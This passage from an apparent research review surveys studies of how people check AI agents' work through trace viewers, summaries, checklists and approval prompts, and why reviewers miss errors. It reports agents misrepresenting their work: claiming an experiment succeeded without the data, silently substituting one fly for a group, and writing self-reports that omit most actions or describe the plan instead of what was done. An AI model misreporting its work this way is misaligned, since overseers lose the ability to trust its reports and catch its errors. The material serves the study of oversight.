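The longest workflows in the approval study had 12 steps, and length made hardly any difference within that range. With the log, volunteers approved 20 of the 60 unsafe requests that came from 12-step workflows and 19 of the 60 that came from shorter ones. With the linked screen, they approved 13 and 16, respectively. The scenarios also differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, but it gives no sign of a threshold below 12 steps.

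Real runs are often far longer, and the experiments that use them measure other things. In *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), eight people answered questions about complete agent runs using two viewers that showed the same categories of information. With the new viewer, which separates types of action visually and draws a timeline, they took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and answered 93% correctly instead of 80%. One participant who scored 50% with the older viewer accounts for part of the difference in accuracy.

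Participants knew from the questions what to find and from the instructions where to look, so the experiment tested their ability to look things up. At these speeds, a reviewer with specific claims to verify could check about 13 in 20 minutes instead of eight, but someone who doesn't yet suspect anything has no list of claims to check.

*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied longer runs. Fourteen researchers each reviewed two runs on questions from their own work. The agent had worked for 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 papers, hypotheses, experiments and other items per run. In one condition participants had the transcript and the items, and in the other they also had a tree of the agent's decisions, linked to the items each decision produced. The transcript already contained every option the agent had considered and dropped, but participants had trouble finding these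 options there. All 14 preferred the tree for understanding what the agent had decided.

With the tree, median workload fell from 12.0 to 8.8 on a 20-point scale, and 13 of the 14 researchers reported a lower workload. Given the result for the bare approval prompt, a lower workload score isn't evidence of a higher catch rate, and Suh and colleagues say their study doesn't establish that the tree improves verification. Three participants found it easier to keep their place without the tree, mostly because they were still learning to use it.

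Six of the researchers then used the system for about a week. One thought from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but then discovered from the tree that the agent had never managed to retrieve the dataset.

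## Experiments that shorten, summarise or fold away the trace

Many agent products fold up a long run, so the user first sees a summary or a list of headings and clicks to see the steps underneath. Interface designers call this progressive disclosure. The usability specialist Jakob Nielsen, in *Progressive Disclosure*, defines it as showing people the most important options first and revealing the specialised ones on a secondary display when they ask. Unlike cutting repetition, folding usually hides text that appears nowhere else on the screen.

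### From word processors to agents

The idea goes back to early graphical interfaces. GUIdebook (2005), an online archive of such interfaces, reproduces a figure about the Xerox Star, a 1980s office computer. The figure's caption explains the term. Star users chose the spacing before a paragraph from preset values, and a box for typing a different number appeared only if they picked "Other".

Experimental support came from the "training wheels" interface. In *Blocking Learner Error States in a Training-Wheels System*, Carroll and Carrithers (1984) disabled functions in a commercial word processor that beginners seldom need but that can lead them into errors and confusion. In two experiments, beginners learned more efficiently with the restricted version, whether they learned by doing or from a book. Nielsen describes a related study they published the same year, in which beginners with training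 wheels learned to type a letter faster and did better on a comprehension test. Those with the full program spent almost a quarter of their time recovering from errors that the restricted version made impossible.

This is good evidence about beginners learning software, but it has little to do with hiding information. The blocked commands stayed on the menu, and anyone who chose one got a message that it wasn't available. *Learning a word processing system with training wheels and guided exploration* (Catrambone and Carroll, 1987) describes the aim as sparing new users the consequences of certain common errors. A reviewer is instead looking for errors that the agent has already made, and folding a step does nothing to prevent those.

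Nielsen also argues from Hick's law, a 1952 finding that the time people take to choose among n equally likely options grows with log₂(n + 1). This value is about 5 for 30 options and 2 for three, so showing three steps instead of 30 should cut decision time by about 60%. But a reviewer has to look for an error that could be in any of the 30 steps, including the 27 folded ones, which is a different task from choosing one option.

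He advises designers to decide what to hide by counting how often people use each feature. This works well for a word processor, but the count could mislead in a transcript. Suppose the shop's programmers review 100 runs and need the order file in only two of them, both of which have a silent defect. A designer who went by usage would fold the file away, including in those two runs.

Nielsen recommends that an agent's first screen show the outcome and any action awaiting approval, such as spending money or deleting files, and that the full log be one click away. In his view, a running commentary on dozens of tool calls is about as hard to use as a settings page crowded with switches, but nobody should trust an agent that hides its log completely. He also warns designers never to fold away anything critical to a decision, because a hidden warning can lead to an incident, while a hidden convenience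 only takes an extra click to reach. That is sensible, but some defects produce no warning, so the rule doesn't tell a designer which step to leave open. In runs that last a week, he expects the agent to decide what to show, which would mean that the system under review chooses the reviewer's evidence.

Chatbots already fold their reasoning behind a small triangle that the user can click, and Magentic-UI lets the user collapse each step of the agent's plan into a summary of its actions. Lyon, Pea and colleagues (2026) point out in *LINK*, a library of design patterns for educational software, that a simpler interface can reduce extraneous demands but also remove work that is central to the learning goal. Folding a transcript could similarly remove the reviewer's central work, which is comparing steps.

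### A price formula, shown and hidden

People sometimes do better when they see less. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people that tested, among other things, whether seeing the inside of a statistical model helps people correct its mistakes. The models were far simpler than today's agents. Each was a formula that estimated the price of a New York apartment by adding fixed amounts for things such as bathrooms and floor area.

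In the first experiment, the researchers randomly divided 1,250 people into five groups. Two groups saw a formula with all its numbers, which used two facts about the apartment for one group and eight for the other. Two more groups had the same models as a "black box", with the formula hidden, and the fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and for all but one apartment the four groups with a model also saw the same predicted price.

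Most of the test apartments were ordinary, but the last one had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its predicted price was much too high. The researchers measured how far people's own estimates differed from that prediction.

People who could see the formula stayed closer to the mistaken price. In the version of the paper published in 2021, the two groups that saw the formula gave average estimates of $1.48 million and $1.38 million, while the two groups with a black box gave $1.36 million and $1.25 million. Estimates were roughly $125,000, or 9%, higher when the formula was shown. People with no model gave lower estimates than people with one. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth, produced nearly the same pattern.

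The researchers suspected information overload. With so many numbers in view, people may have failed to notice the unusual number of bathrooms. Two further experiments fit this explanation. In the third, people estimated every price before they saw any model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes about as well as the others. In the fourth, some people got a message saying that the apartment was unusual. People shown the formula did worse again when there was no message, but the difference essentially disappeared when there was one.

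Guessing the model's price first can't be the whole reason the formula did harm. In the first two experiments, people had to guess the price before seeing it, and their guess stayed in view while they made their own estimate. Someone who understood the formula would have guessed a high price and might have kept their own estimate close to it. But the formula still did harm in the fourth experiment, which left out the guess.

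The amount of detail seems to matter as well. Seeing the formula helped people guess what the two-fact model would predict, reducing their average error from $206,000 to $132,000. The longer formula for the eight-fact model didn't help, as people were off by $261,000 on average with it and $239,000 without it. The researchers made the comparison that singles out the longer formula only after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the rest. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023) later found in *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features* that features meant to explain a model's decisions also sometimes led people into mistakes.

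These experiments support hiding only material that the reviewer doesn't need. The black box hid the formula, but everyone could still see the sign of trouble, three bathrooms in a small apartment. Folding the 140-line order file in the shop run would hide the sign of trouble. The message about the unusual apartment removed the disadvantage without hiding anything, but somebody has to know where to put such a message. A program can easily flag an apartment with more bathrooms than bedrooms, but flagging an order status that the agent overlooked would be much harder.

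### Three tasks with a verbose trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues looked for a trace of an agent's work that would be informative without being overwhelming. They ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once in an unmodified version of Magentic-UI, which listed every action, with summaries in between. One of nine completed attempts to put a particular pizza in a shopping cart went wrong. Five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes from a website also went wrong, as did ten of twelve attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

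The ten failures in twelve attempts are joint failures of the person and the agent, so they don't show how often people missed the agent's errors. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three got the right answer. In the pizza order that failed, the participant had added side dishes. The participant read in the log that three items had been added to the cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two.

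The study can't show whether the length of the trace caused the misses, because everyone had the same trace. Some details suggest other causes. A shorter log would still have listed three items. Three participants had doubts about how the agent was working but decided not to look into them. One of them saw that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

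### Three short summaries

For the second study, the researchers designed three summaries of a finished run. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation design was a short written justification of the answer, with names and actions linked to screenshots. The third design listed requirements and assumptions. A requirement is something that must be true for the answer to be right. For example, if the user wants the price of a train ticket on a Friday, the agent must have searched for Fridays. An assumption is a choice the agent made without being asked, such as pricing a museum membership that doesn't cover guests.

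All three designs linked to screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted, and the full trace was always available. Participants judged whether the agent's answer was correct, and could also reply that they had too little information. The counts in this table are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly (of 23) | Correct answers judged correctly (of 12) | Mean time | Times people consulted the full trace |
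|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 (39%) | 11 (92%) | 391 s | 4 |
| Citations | 12 (52%) | 10 (83%) | 390 s | 2 |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 (65%) | 12 (100%) | 525 s | 8 |

People did best with the requirements and assumptions, but they also took about two minutes longer per answer. Part of the advantage may come from the extra time or from consulting the full trace more often.

There are other reasons to doubt the ranking. Each design had its own three tasks, so the flowchart may have had the hardest ones. The first author decided, before the analysis but after seeing how the study went, for which tasks "too little information" counted as a right answer. Eight of the participants had also taken part in the first study. No group worked from the full trace alone, so the results don't show whether any of the summaries helped.

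When participants accepted a wrong answer, the most common reason they gave was that the process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A flowchart encourages this kind of judgement because it shows the steps but not how well the agent carried them out. A flowchart of the shop run would show the agent making a plan, reading two files, editing one, running the tests and reporting success, all of which would look fine.

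A flowchart can still expose a missing step. One task required the agent to check whether a review's author had a child, and one participant rejected the answer because the agent had never done so. To notice this, a reviewer has to know what steps to expect. Some participants said they compared the agent's path with the one they would have taken.

Participants went back to the full trace 14 times in 105 judgements, and only half of them used it at all. These figures are a rare measurement of how often people look at what a summary leaves out, and they suggest a low value for o in the simple model of folding. The value may be even lower in daily use, because these participants knew that their only job was to judge the answer.

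Yet the full trace came first when eight of the participants ranked the displays by how well each supported checking, and last when all 12 ranked them by preference. Participants seem to have known where the evidence was but found it too tedious to read.

### A checklist on top of the full trace

In the third study, the researchers compared the ordinary trace with a guided version, and twelve new participants used both. The guided version kept all the text and screenshots and added highlights, a short summary, and a list of requirements and assumptions to help participants decide where to look. Clicking on a requirement took the participant to the matching place in the trace.

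Each participant judged four answers with either version, and half of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary trace and 77.1% with the guides. Readers can work out the numbers behind these percentages from the paper's average confidence ratings.

| | Ordinary trace | Trace with guides |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Correct answers accepted (of 24) | 22 | 24 |
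| Mean time when catching a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The catch rate was 54% with both versions. The difference in accuracy comes entirely from two false alarms with the ordinary trace, so it could easily be chance.

Participants caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the guides (g = −0.65), but the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so there may be no difference. Several participants liked having less to search through, though others still found the amount of material overwhelming.

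The most worrying result is that participants who missed an error were more confident with the guides (g = 0.85). The interval, from 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero, and each average comes from only 11 missed errors. In the table, people who accepted an answer after seeing the ordinary trace were much less confident when it was wrong, so a team could have used their confidence ratings to decide which answers to recheck. With the guides, they were about equally confident whether the answer was right or wrong. If this difference is real, the guides make confidence ratings less useful for finding missed errors.

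The way the researchers made the guides probably contributed. They wrote the guides for both studies by hand, to test designs before building software to produce them, and they followed the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the checklist in the third study showed a green tick for it. In the shop run, "leave out refunded orders" would get a tick and a link to the edit that skips the status "refunded". The tick would repeat the agent's mistake but look like the result of a check.

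That choice is realistic, since software that built its checklist from the agent's account would make the same mistake. A program that tested each requirement independently might do better. But people who write guides by hand probably choose the relevant passages more carefully than a program would. Measuring the net effect of these differences would require repeating the study with automatically generated guides.

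Participants also worked harder than most users would. They could use a browser freely, and many did the task themselves to check the agent's answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that this may have made the results for the two versions more similar. Several participants said they wouldn't go to such trouble in everyday life, especially when little was at stake. A person who relied only on what the interface showed might have gained more from the guides, or been misled more often by the ticks.

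### Evidence pages from a web agent's run

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) began by measuring how much of a web agent's run a person needs in order to check the answer. Two researchers went through 96 runs by hand and marked a step as evidence if someone would need it to trace or verify how the agent reached its answer. The average run had 12.3 steps, of which 3.1 were evidence. The rest were failed attempts, abandoned searches, and actions such as loading a homepage or scrolling.

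The definition starts from the agent's answer, so an abandoned search doesn't count as evidence, even if abandoning it was the agent's mistake. These figures therefore don't show that a designer could safely fold three quarters of the steps.

HANSEL is a program that selects the evidence automatically. A language model goes through the run and picks the web pages that the answer depended on. The program then opens these as live pages, repeats the agent's clicks and filters, and highlights the relevant parts in red. In one example, a user asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. The reviewer sees the page of listings as the agent left it, sorted by price, and can notice that the agent searched Highland Park instead. They can then correct the location on the page and get the right listings.

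The model found 86% of the pages that the researchers had marked as evidence, and 80% of the pages it selected were ones they had marked.

In the user study, 14 people each checked eight answers, four of which were wrong. They alternated between HANSEL and a plain interface that showed the answer and links to the agent's sources. Both interfaces also offered the full list of the agent's steps. People had five minutes per answer and had to submit a correct one, so they had to fix errors as well as notice them.

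When people submitted the correct answer, they took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 seconds with the plain interface, a statistically significant difference. They also rated the work as less effort with HANSEL. They submitted the correct answer in 46 of 56 cases with HANSEL (82.1%) and 42 of 56 with the plain interface (75.0%), a difference that could well be due to chance. When the agent's answer was wrong, they submitted the correct one in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL (67.9%) and 17 of 28 with the plain interface (60.7%).

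People saved time by doing less checking themselves. With the plain interface, they often repeated the agent's search in their own browser and compared the results. With HANSEL, they nearly always went to the evidence pages first, and hardly anyone began with the full list of steps. In half of the cases they got right, they never left the program.

Accuracy didn't suffer, but the four wrong answers came from mistakes that a reviewer could see on the pages the agent had used. In two of them, the agent had sorted or filtered a page incorrectly. In the other two, it had misjudged a page or searched in the wrong place. A tool that selects pages by their contribution to the answer would probably leave out a page that the agent opened early, overlooked and never returned to.

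Confidence rose here as well, from 4.82 to 6.05 on a seven-point scale. Zhang and colleagues report that some participants used the evidence pages as a starting point for their own checks, while others only made sure that the agent had taken the expected actions and accepted the answer without examining whether those actions were right.

Selection can also reveal a gap that a long record obscures. In one task in the collection, the agent had to find the wheelchair-accessible bar closest to a museum in Philadelphia. It answered from what it already knew rather than from any page it had visited. A reviewer reading the full log would have to notice that the evidence was missing among many steps. HANSEL would have no evidence pages to display, so the gap would be hard to overlook.

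### Folded and unfolded versions of one trace

None of these experiments compared a folded trace with the same trace unfolded. Carroll and Carrithers disabled commands, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues hid a formula. In the second Magentic-UI study, people used three different summaries, but nobody worked without one. In the third study and the HANSEL study, people had the full record in both conditions, and the conditions differed in the help people had finding their way through it.

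The ReTrace experiment came closest to testing folding on its own. Its visual layouts hid a model's reasoning until the reader clicked, but they also added summaries, and the questions were too easy to reveal a difference in accuracy. None of these experiments tested replacing exact repeats with a reference to the first copy, or deleting steps.

The faster checking in the HANSEL study is therefore evidence for good guides, not for hiding the rest of the record. The Magentic-UI results don't show that folding is harmful either, since the flowchart's poor score may be due to its tasks. Researchers could test folding in Magentic-UI, where plan steps already open and close, by giving one group the steps closed and another group the same steps open. They would need to plant some errors whose only evidence is inside a closed step, or folding would look safer than it is.

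## Studies of reviewers who had the evidence and still missed the error

If people miss errors mainly because they have too much to hold in mind, they should catch most of them when the material is short and nothing is hidden. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this. Thirty-six people used a coding agent to complete six small Python tasks, such as adding up each member's charges. In two tasks, the agent's first version of the code was correct. In two others, it had an error that made the provided checks fail. In the last two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements.

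Participants could reopen the requirements at any time, read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent. The researchers had also told them that the checks covered only basic functionality. They readily noticed the errors that made the checks fail, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). A third of the tasks had a silent defect, so these misses can't be due to the rarity that makes baggage screeners miss weapons. The paper doesn't report how often participants "corrected" code that was already right.

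### The 43 defects that participants didn't fix

In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the example from the task description would not have revealed this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge, which checks a different requirement. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund for the same member, but would then have to realise that the nonzero total should be zero.

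Dissanayake and colleagues recorded how far participants got along this path in each of the 71 cases. The last column follows from their counts.

| Furthest stage | Cases that got at least this far | Failures that stopped here |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the required checks | 71 | 6 |
| Did some further checking | 65 | 23 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 5 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 5 |
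| Recognised the defect | 30 | 4 |
| Fixed it | 26 | none |

Participants fixed two more defects outside this path, which brings the total to 28.

In 29 of the 43 failures (67%), the participant never checked anything specific to the task. Most of these participants did some other check, such as rerunning an example that already worked or asking the agent to check its code without saying what to look for. In just five failures, the participant produced the evidence but didn't see what it meant. These look most like cases of overload, since the participant had to relate an output to a requirement and failed to.

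Overload may have contributed to the other failures too. The faulty code was on the screen throughout, and someone struggling to follow it may settle for rerunning an example. Assigning the stages also involves some judgement. When a second researcher coded about a quarter of the participants' messages and test code, the two researchers agreed 75% of the time.

### Six defects and one-line statements

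Some silent defects were far harder to find than others.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 6.1 min |
| Tags | Merges "HIIT" and "hiit", then separates them again when sorting | 6 of 12 | 10.1 min |
| Waitlist | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 6.4 min |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first listed reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 7.9 min |
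| Attendance | Drops members from their second class | 3 of 12 | 7.3 min |
| Conflicts | Merges back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 | 8.7 min |

The defect that participants missed most often was also one of the smallest. The code compared class times with "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", so it treated a class ending at 11 as overlapping with one starting at 11. To see the error, participants had to relate one symbol to one rule about back-to-back classes. In the tags task, they had to follow the data through two steps, yet half of them found the defect. If element interactivity decided which defects people miss, participants would probably have missed the tags defect more often than the overlap defect.

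A cognitive load theorist could object that this count is too low. Merging time slots room by room is fairly complicated, and a programmer who has to work out the whole procedure must relate far more than two elements. Nobody counted the elements before the experiment, so neither count is a prediction. A simpler explanation is that testing a refund is obvious, while few people think of testing two back-to-back classes.

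Programmers also miss errors when they have even less to read. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with a brief statement in code of a condition that the function's result should meet. The programmers had to judge whether each statement was right. They rejected 49% of the wrong statements and 26% of the correct ones, and their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

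Length can't be the cause here, but overload still could be, because a single line can have high element interactivity. One wrong statement was about a function that lists the values two lists have in common. The statement holds for many inputs but fails when the first list contains a shared value twice, and none of the examples beside the function included such a list. A programmer who worked through those examples correctly would have found nothing wrong unless they also thought to try a repeated value.

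Some statements came with a comment in plain English, but overall the comments didn't help. Poor comments lowered accuracy compared with exact ones, and they made people more confident than having no comment (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5).

### Time, skill and confidence

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. People who hurry probably do miss more, but the comparison exaggerates the benefit of taking longer, because anyone who finds a defect has to repair it and test the repair. Time doesn't explain the differences between tasks, since participants spent longer on the class times task than on the billing task but did far worse on it.

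Skill made a clearer difference. Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experts may do better because they hold larger chunks in mind or because they know which cases tend to break, and the result fits both explanations equally well. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

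Participants' confidence was almost useless as a warning of failure. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution as 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. However, participants gave these ratings after finishing the task, so finding a bug could have raised their rating of how thoroughly they had checked.

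The researchers also looked for bodily signs of overload. Heart and breathing measurements from a smartwatch didn't differ between fixed and missed defects, and eye movements weren't a dependable sign either. People who fixed defects moved their eyes to new points less often on average, but the difference reversed when the researchers compared each person with themselves. These results don't support overload, but they are only weak evidence against it, because averages over a whole task could hide a short peak in load. Measures that work for ordinary programming may also fail when people work with AI. In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026), skin conductance was associated with performance during parts of the work done without AI, but not during work done with AI.

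Participants filled in a workload questionnaire after every task. Comparing the scores for fixed and missed defects would have been more direct, but the paper doesn't do this.

### Learning that the agent had been wrong

After three tasks, participants saw the results for their solutions and then did three more. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. They did extra checking about as often in both rounds (about 92% and 91% of cases), but the quality of their checks improved. The share of cases in which they produced evidence of the defect rose from 42% to 57%, and the share in which they recognised it rose from 31% to 54%. The improvements in recognising and fixing defects were statistically significant, but the improvement in producing evidence was not. One participant, who had failed a task they thought had gone well, said the results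 "made me think there might be a trap in the questions".

The screen showed about as much information in the second round as in the first, so having less information on the screen can't explain the gain. Practice may explain part of it, because participants knew the interface by then and may have had more working memory available. No group did both rounds without seeing results, so the experiment can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of the warning.

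A visible failure seemed to have a shorter effect. When a silent defect came in the next task, participants fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When they did one task with correct code in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9%). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure made people more careful and that a single success undid this. They call the evidence suggestive, since the 11 cases came from only six people.

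The numbers also fit that explanation poorly. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If their extra caution had worn off, the rate after a gap should have returned to about 39%. It was far lower, which suggests that those six people, or the tasks they happened to get, account for much of the difference.

### How developers say they review agents' work

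Interviews suggest that in everyday work many people stop reading long before memory could limit them. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used agents regularly. Most never set out to read the agent's reasoning, and the few who looked at it only skimmed it. When they reviewed finished work, many assumed the agent had followed the agreed plan and treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One said "it's easier to review test results" than to go through the code.

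Reviewers put in more effort when more was at stake. One developer read and approved every line of code in larger systems, because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how it worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Participants in the experiment with silent defects made similar judgements. One said the tasks felt low stakes and so needed less effort.

Reading all the code isn't always enough to catch mistakes. A third developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and it all "looked legit". They had the motive and the time to check the code, but probably didn't know what a mistake in Go looks like.

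Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 115 practitioners. Of these, 74% said they review an agent's changes by hand, and 67% said they check its reasoning, logs or record of steps. Respondents could select several methods, and their answers don't show how often they use each one or how closely they look. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About three quarters said they looked more closely at riskier requests, in which the agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

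In *I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and colleagues, 2026), four engineers used an agent to write a script that copied data between spreadsheets. All four paid close attention while planning the task. While the agent worked, two of them looked away from the laptop, and a third made the remark in the paper's title. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script had, and only two understood what the first function did.

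Catalan and colleagues describe the large amount of text as extraneous load, and it may have felt that way. But a person who is looking around the room isn't using up working memory on the text, so the limit seems to have been the engineers' willingness to read rather than their working memory. The study also doesn't show that the engineers missed anything. It had no planted errors, and someone can check a spreadsheet properly without counting the functions in the script.

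### One fly in place of the group

Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on research tasks. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a light was on and when it was off. It should have calculated averages for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used one fly's data to stand in for all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the final figures fell within the laboratory's tolerance. The scientists at first believed the agent had succeeded, and discovered the shortcut only when they went through the steps of the run.

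The scientists could recognise the mistake because they knew the laboratory's rule of calculating values for each fly before averaging. A reviewer who didn't know the rule might have found the same steps reasonable.

Another possible error in this laboratory arises because Python numbers the first item in a list 0 and MATLAB numbers it 1. If an agent passes frame numbers from one to the other without adjusting them, every label ends up on the neighbouring frame of the video. The code still runs, and the graph still looks plausible. The lead researcher quickly checks graphs of walking flies by looking at whether the left and right legs alternate. This is a good way to notice that the agent has plotted the wrong data, but it doesn't reveal labels that are one frame off, because the legs still alternate.

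Neither mistake depends on the length of the record, though length does affect whether anyone looks at it. Passi and Singh give the example of five cooperating agents that answered a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

Skipping such a record can be reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one run in a hundred contains an error and a careful reading catches 60% of errors. Reading 100 runs at half an hour each takes 50 hours and catches 0.6 errors on average, or one error per 83 hours. If a shorter trace took ten minutes to read and the catch rate stayed the same, a reviewer would catch one error per 28 hours. Some reviewers who refuse to read the long version would read the short one, so shortening the trace could increase the number of errors caught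 even if no reviewer was overloaded.

### Load that people don't notice

Some evidence suggests that checking an AI system's work takes up attention. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), developers read code with and without an AI assistant while responding to a small signal on the skin. People respond to such a signal more slowly when they have less attention to spare. With the assistant, the developers responded 11.2% more slowly, but their workload ratings were no different. A reviewer can apparently be under more load without noticing it, so a low rating doesn't prove they had spare capacity.

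The paper attributes the extra load to the second task of managing the assistant and comparing its answers with the developers' own understanding of the code. The extra load was about the same for short and long code, which suggests that it came from comparing answers and switching between tasks. There was no sign of a length at which the load suddenly rises.

Comparison of this kind may also tire people. *When Help Hurts*, CHI 2026 map's online review of a conference paper by Guangrui Fan and colleagues, describes an experiment with 60 people and three Python tasks. Participants worked without AI or with the same language model in one of several interfaces. With AI they worked faster, got more correct results and reported a lower workload. But stress and fatigue rose over the tasks, and an index of "verification load" partly accounted for the rise. The index combines failures, the time before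 the code first compiles, rewriting, pauses and switches between activities. It doesn't count missed errors, so it can't show whether tired programmers caught fewer of them.

Counting pauses as a burden is also questionable. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who fixed a silent defect spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed one. The first group may have been reading and thinking. A company that redesigned its tool to lower the index could reduce checking along with fatigue.

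The strongest support for cognitive load theory comes from *Precision Proactivity* (Lepine, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a study of 34 finance professionals who carried out a complex valuation with a chatbot. The researchers estimated load from the text of the conversations, using signs such as incoherence and changes of task. Extraneous load was about three times as strongly associated with lower-quality work as intrinsic load was, and less experienced people suffered more from it. This is roughly what the theory predicts. But a confused conversation can lead to poor work for other reasons, and the researchers did not measure what the professionals held in mind. They measured the quality of a report, so the study provides little evidence about whether the professionals overlooked the chatbot's mistakes.

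Careful checking can also cause cognitive load. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), a developer said that AI hadn't eased their cognitive load, because they were accountable for the result and went through it "line by line".

### Memory, motive and knowing what to look for

These studies suggest that overload isn't the main reason people miss errors in short material, though it may still matter for some people and some errors. Skilled programmers did better, and in the code review experiment by Baum and colleagues, people with higher working memory scores found more of the defects that depended on several parts of the code. The tasks with silent defects took about eight minutes on average, so they can't show what happens when someone reviews a transcript with thousands of steps.

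Low motivation explains the six cases in which participants ran only the required checks, and probably much of what developers describe in interviews. But it can't fully explain the silent defects, because participants did more than was required in the other 65 of the 71 cases.

In 28 of the 43 failures, participants did extra checking that couldn't have revealed the defect. The most direct explanation is that they didn't know what evidence to look for. Low motivation is hard to rule out, though, because asking the agent to "check the code" is also the least effort a person can make. One participant had copied the requirements to the agent and asked it to handle edge cases (unusual inputs), which could reflect either problem. Participants improved in the second round, but this doesn't show which problem they had, because seeing the results gave them both a reason to look harder and a hint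 about what kinds of mistake to expect.

The explanations call for different remedies. A shorter trace should help people who are overloaded or unwilling to read, but it does little for someone who doesn't know what to look for. Dissanayake and colleagues propose that tools show which requirements the passing checks don't test, but they haven't tried this. The tools would have to build that list from something other than the agent's own account, or it could repeat the agent's mistakes, as the green ticks did in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.

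In the shop run, ordinary software could produce part of the list by comparing the order statuses in the tests with the three in the order file and reporting that no test uses "refunded_by_staff". A reviewer who saw that line beside the 14 passes would know what to try next. The same method wouldn't have found the fly that stood in for the group, because the rule against it wasn't a list of values in a file.

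## Measurements of what agents' summaries leave out

Many developers read little of a run beyond the agent's self-report, so evidence of an error has to be in that report, or easy to find from it, for them to notice it. Several groups have recently measured how much of a run these reports contain. Their readers and judges were mostly language models, so the results measure the evidence available to a reviewer, not how many errors a person would catch.

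### About one action in eleven

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The median session had 59 actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and the median self-report made four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action and measured the share of actions left over:

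omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim ÷ all actions)

Omission averaged 0.906, so the agents mentioned about one action in eleven.

That figure mostly reflects how short the reports are. Since a claim can match only one action, four claims about 59 actions give an omission of at least 1 − 4/59, or 0.93, however well the agent chose them. In the shop run, the self-report covers two of the agent's four actions, the edit and the tests, so omission is 0.5. If the agent had added "I read the order file", omission would fall to 0.25, but the reader would still know nothing about the third order status.

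### Reports that stay close to the plan

Agents often state a plan and then do something else. To see which of the two a self-report resembles, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced the plan, the log of actions and the report to sequences of six types of action, including "read", "write" and "execute". Divergence is the share of planned steps that are missing from the log or out of order there. It averaged 0.36 in the 2,646 sessions with a recoverable plan. Containment is the share of the report's steps that appear, in the same order, in one of the other sequences. The drift measure, which they call repair, is a difference:

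repair = containment in the plan − containment in the log

Suppose the plan is to read, write and execute, but the agent only reads and writes. Its report implies that it wrote and executed. All of the report's steps are in the plan and half are in the log, so repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive value means the report is closer to the plan than to what happened.

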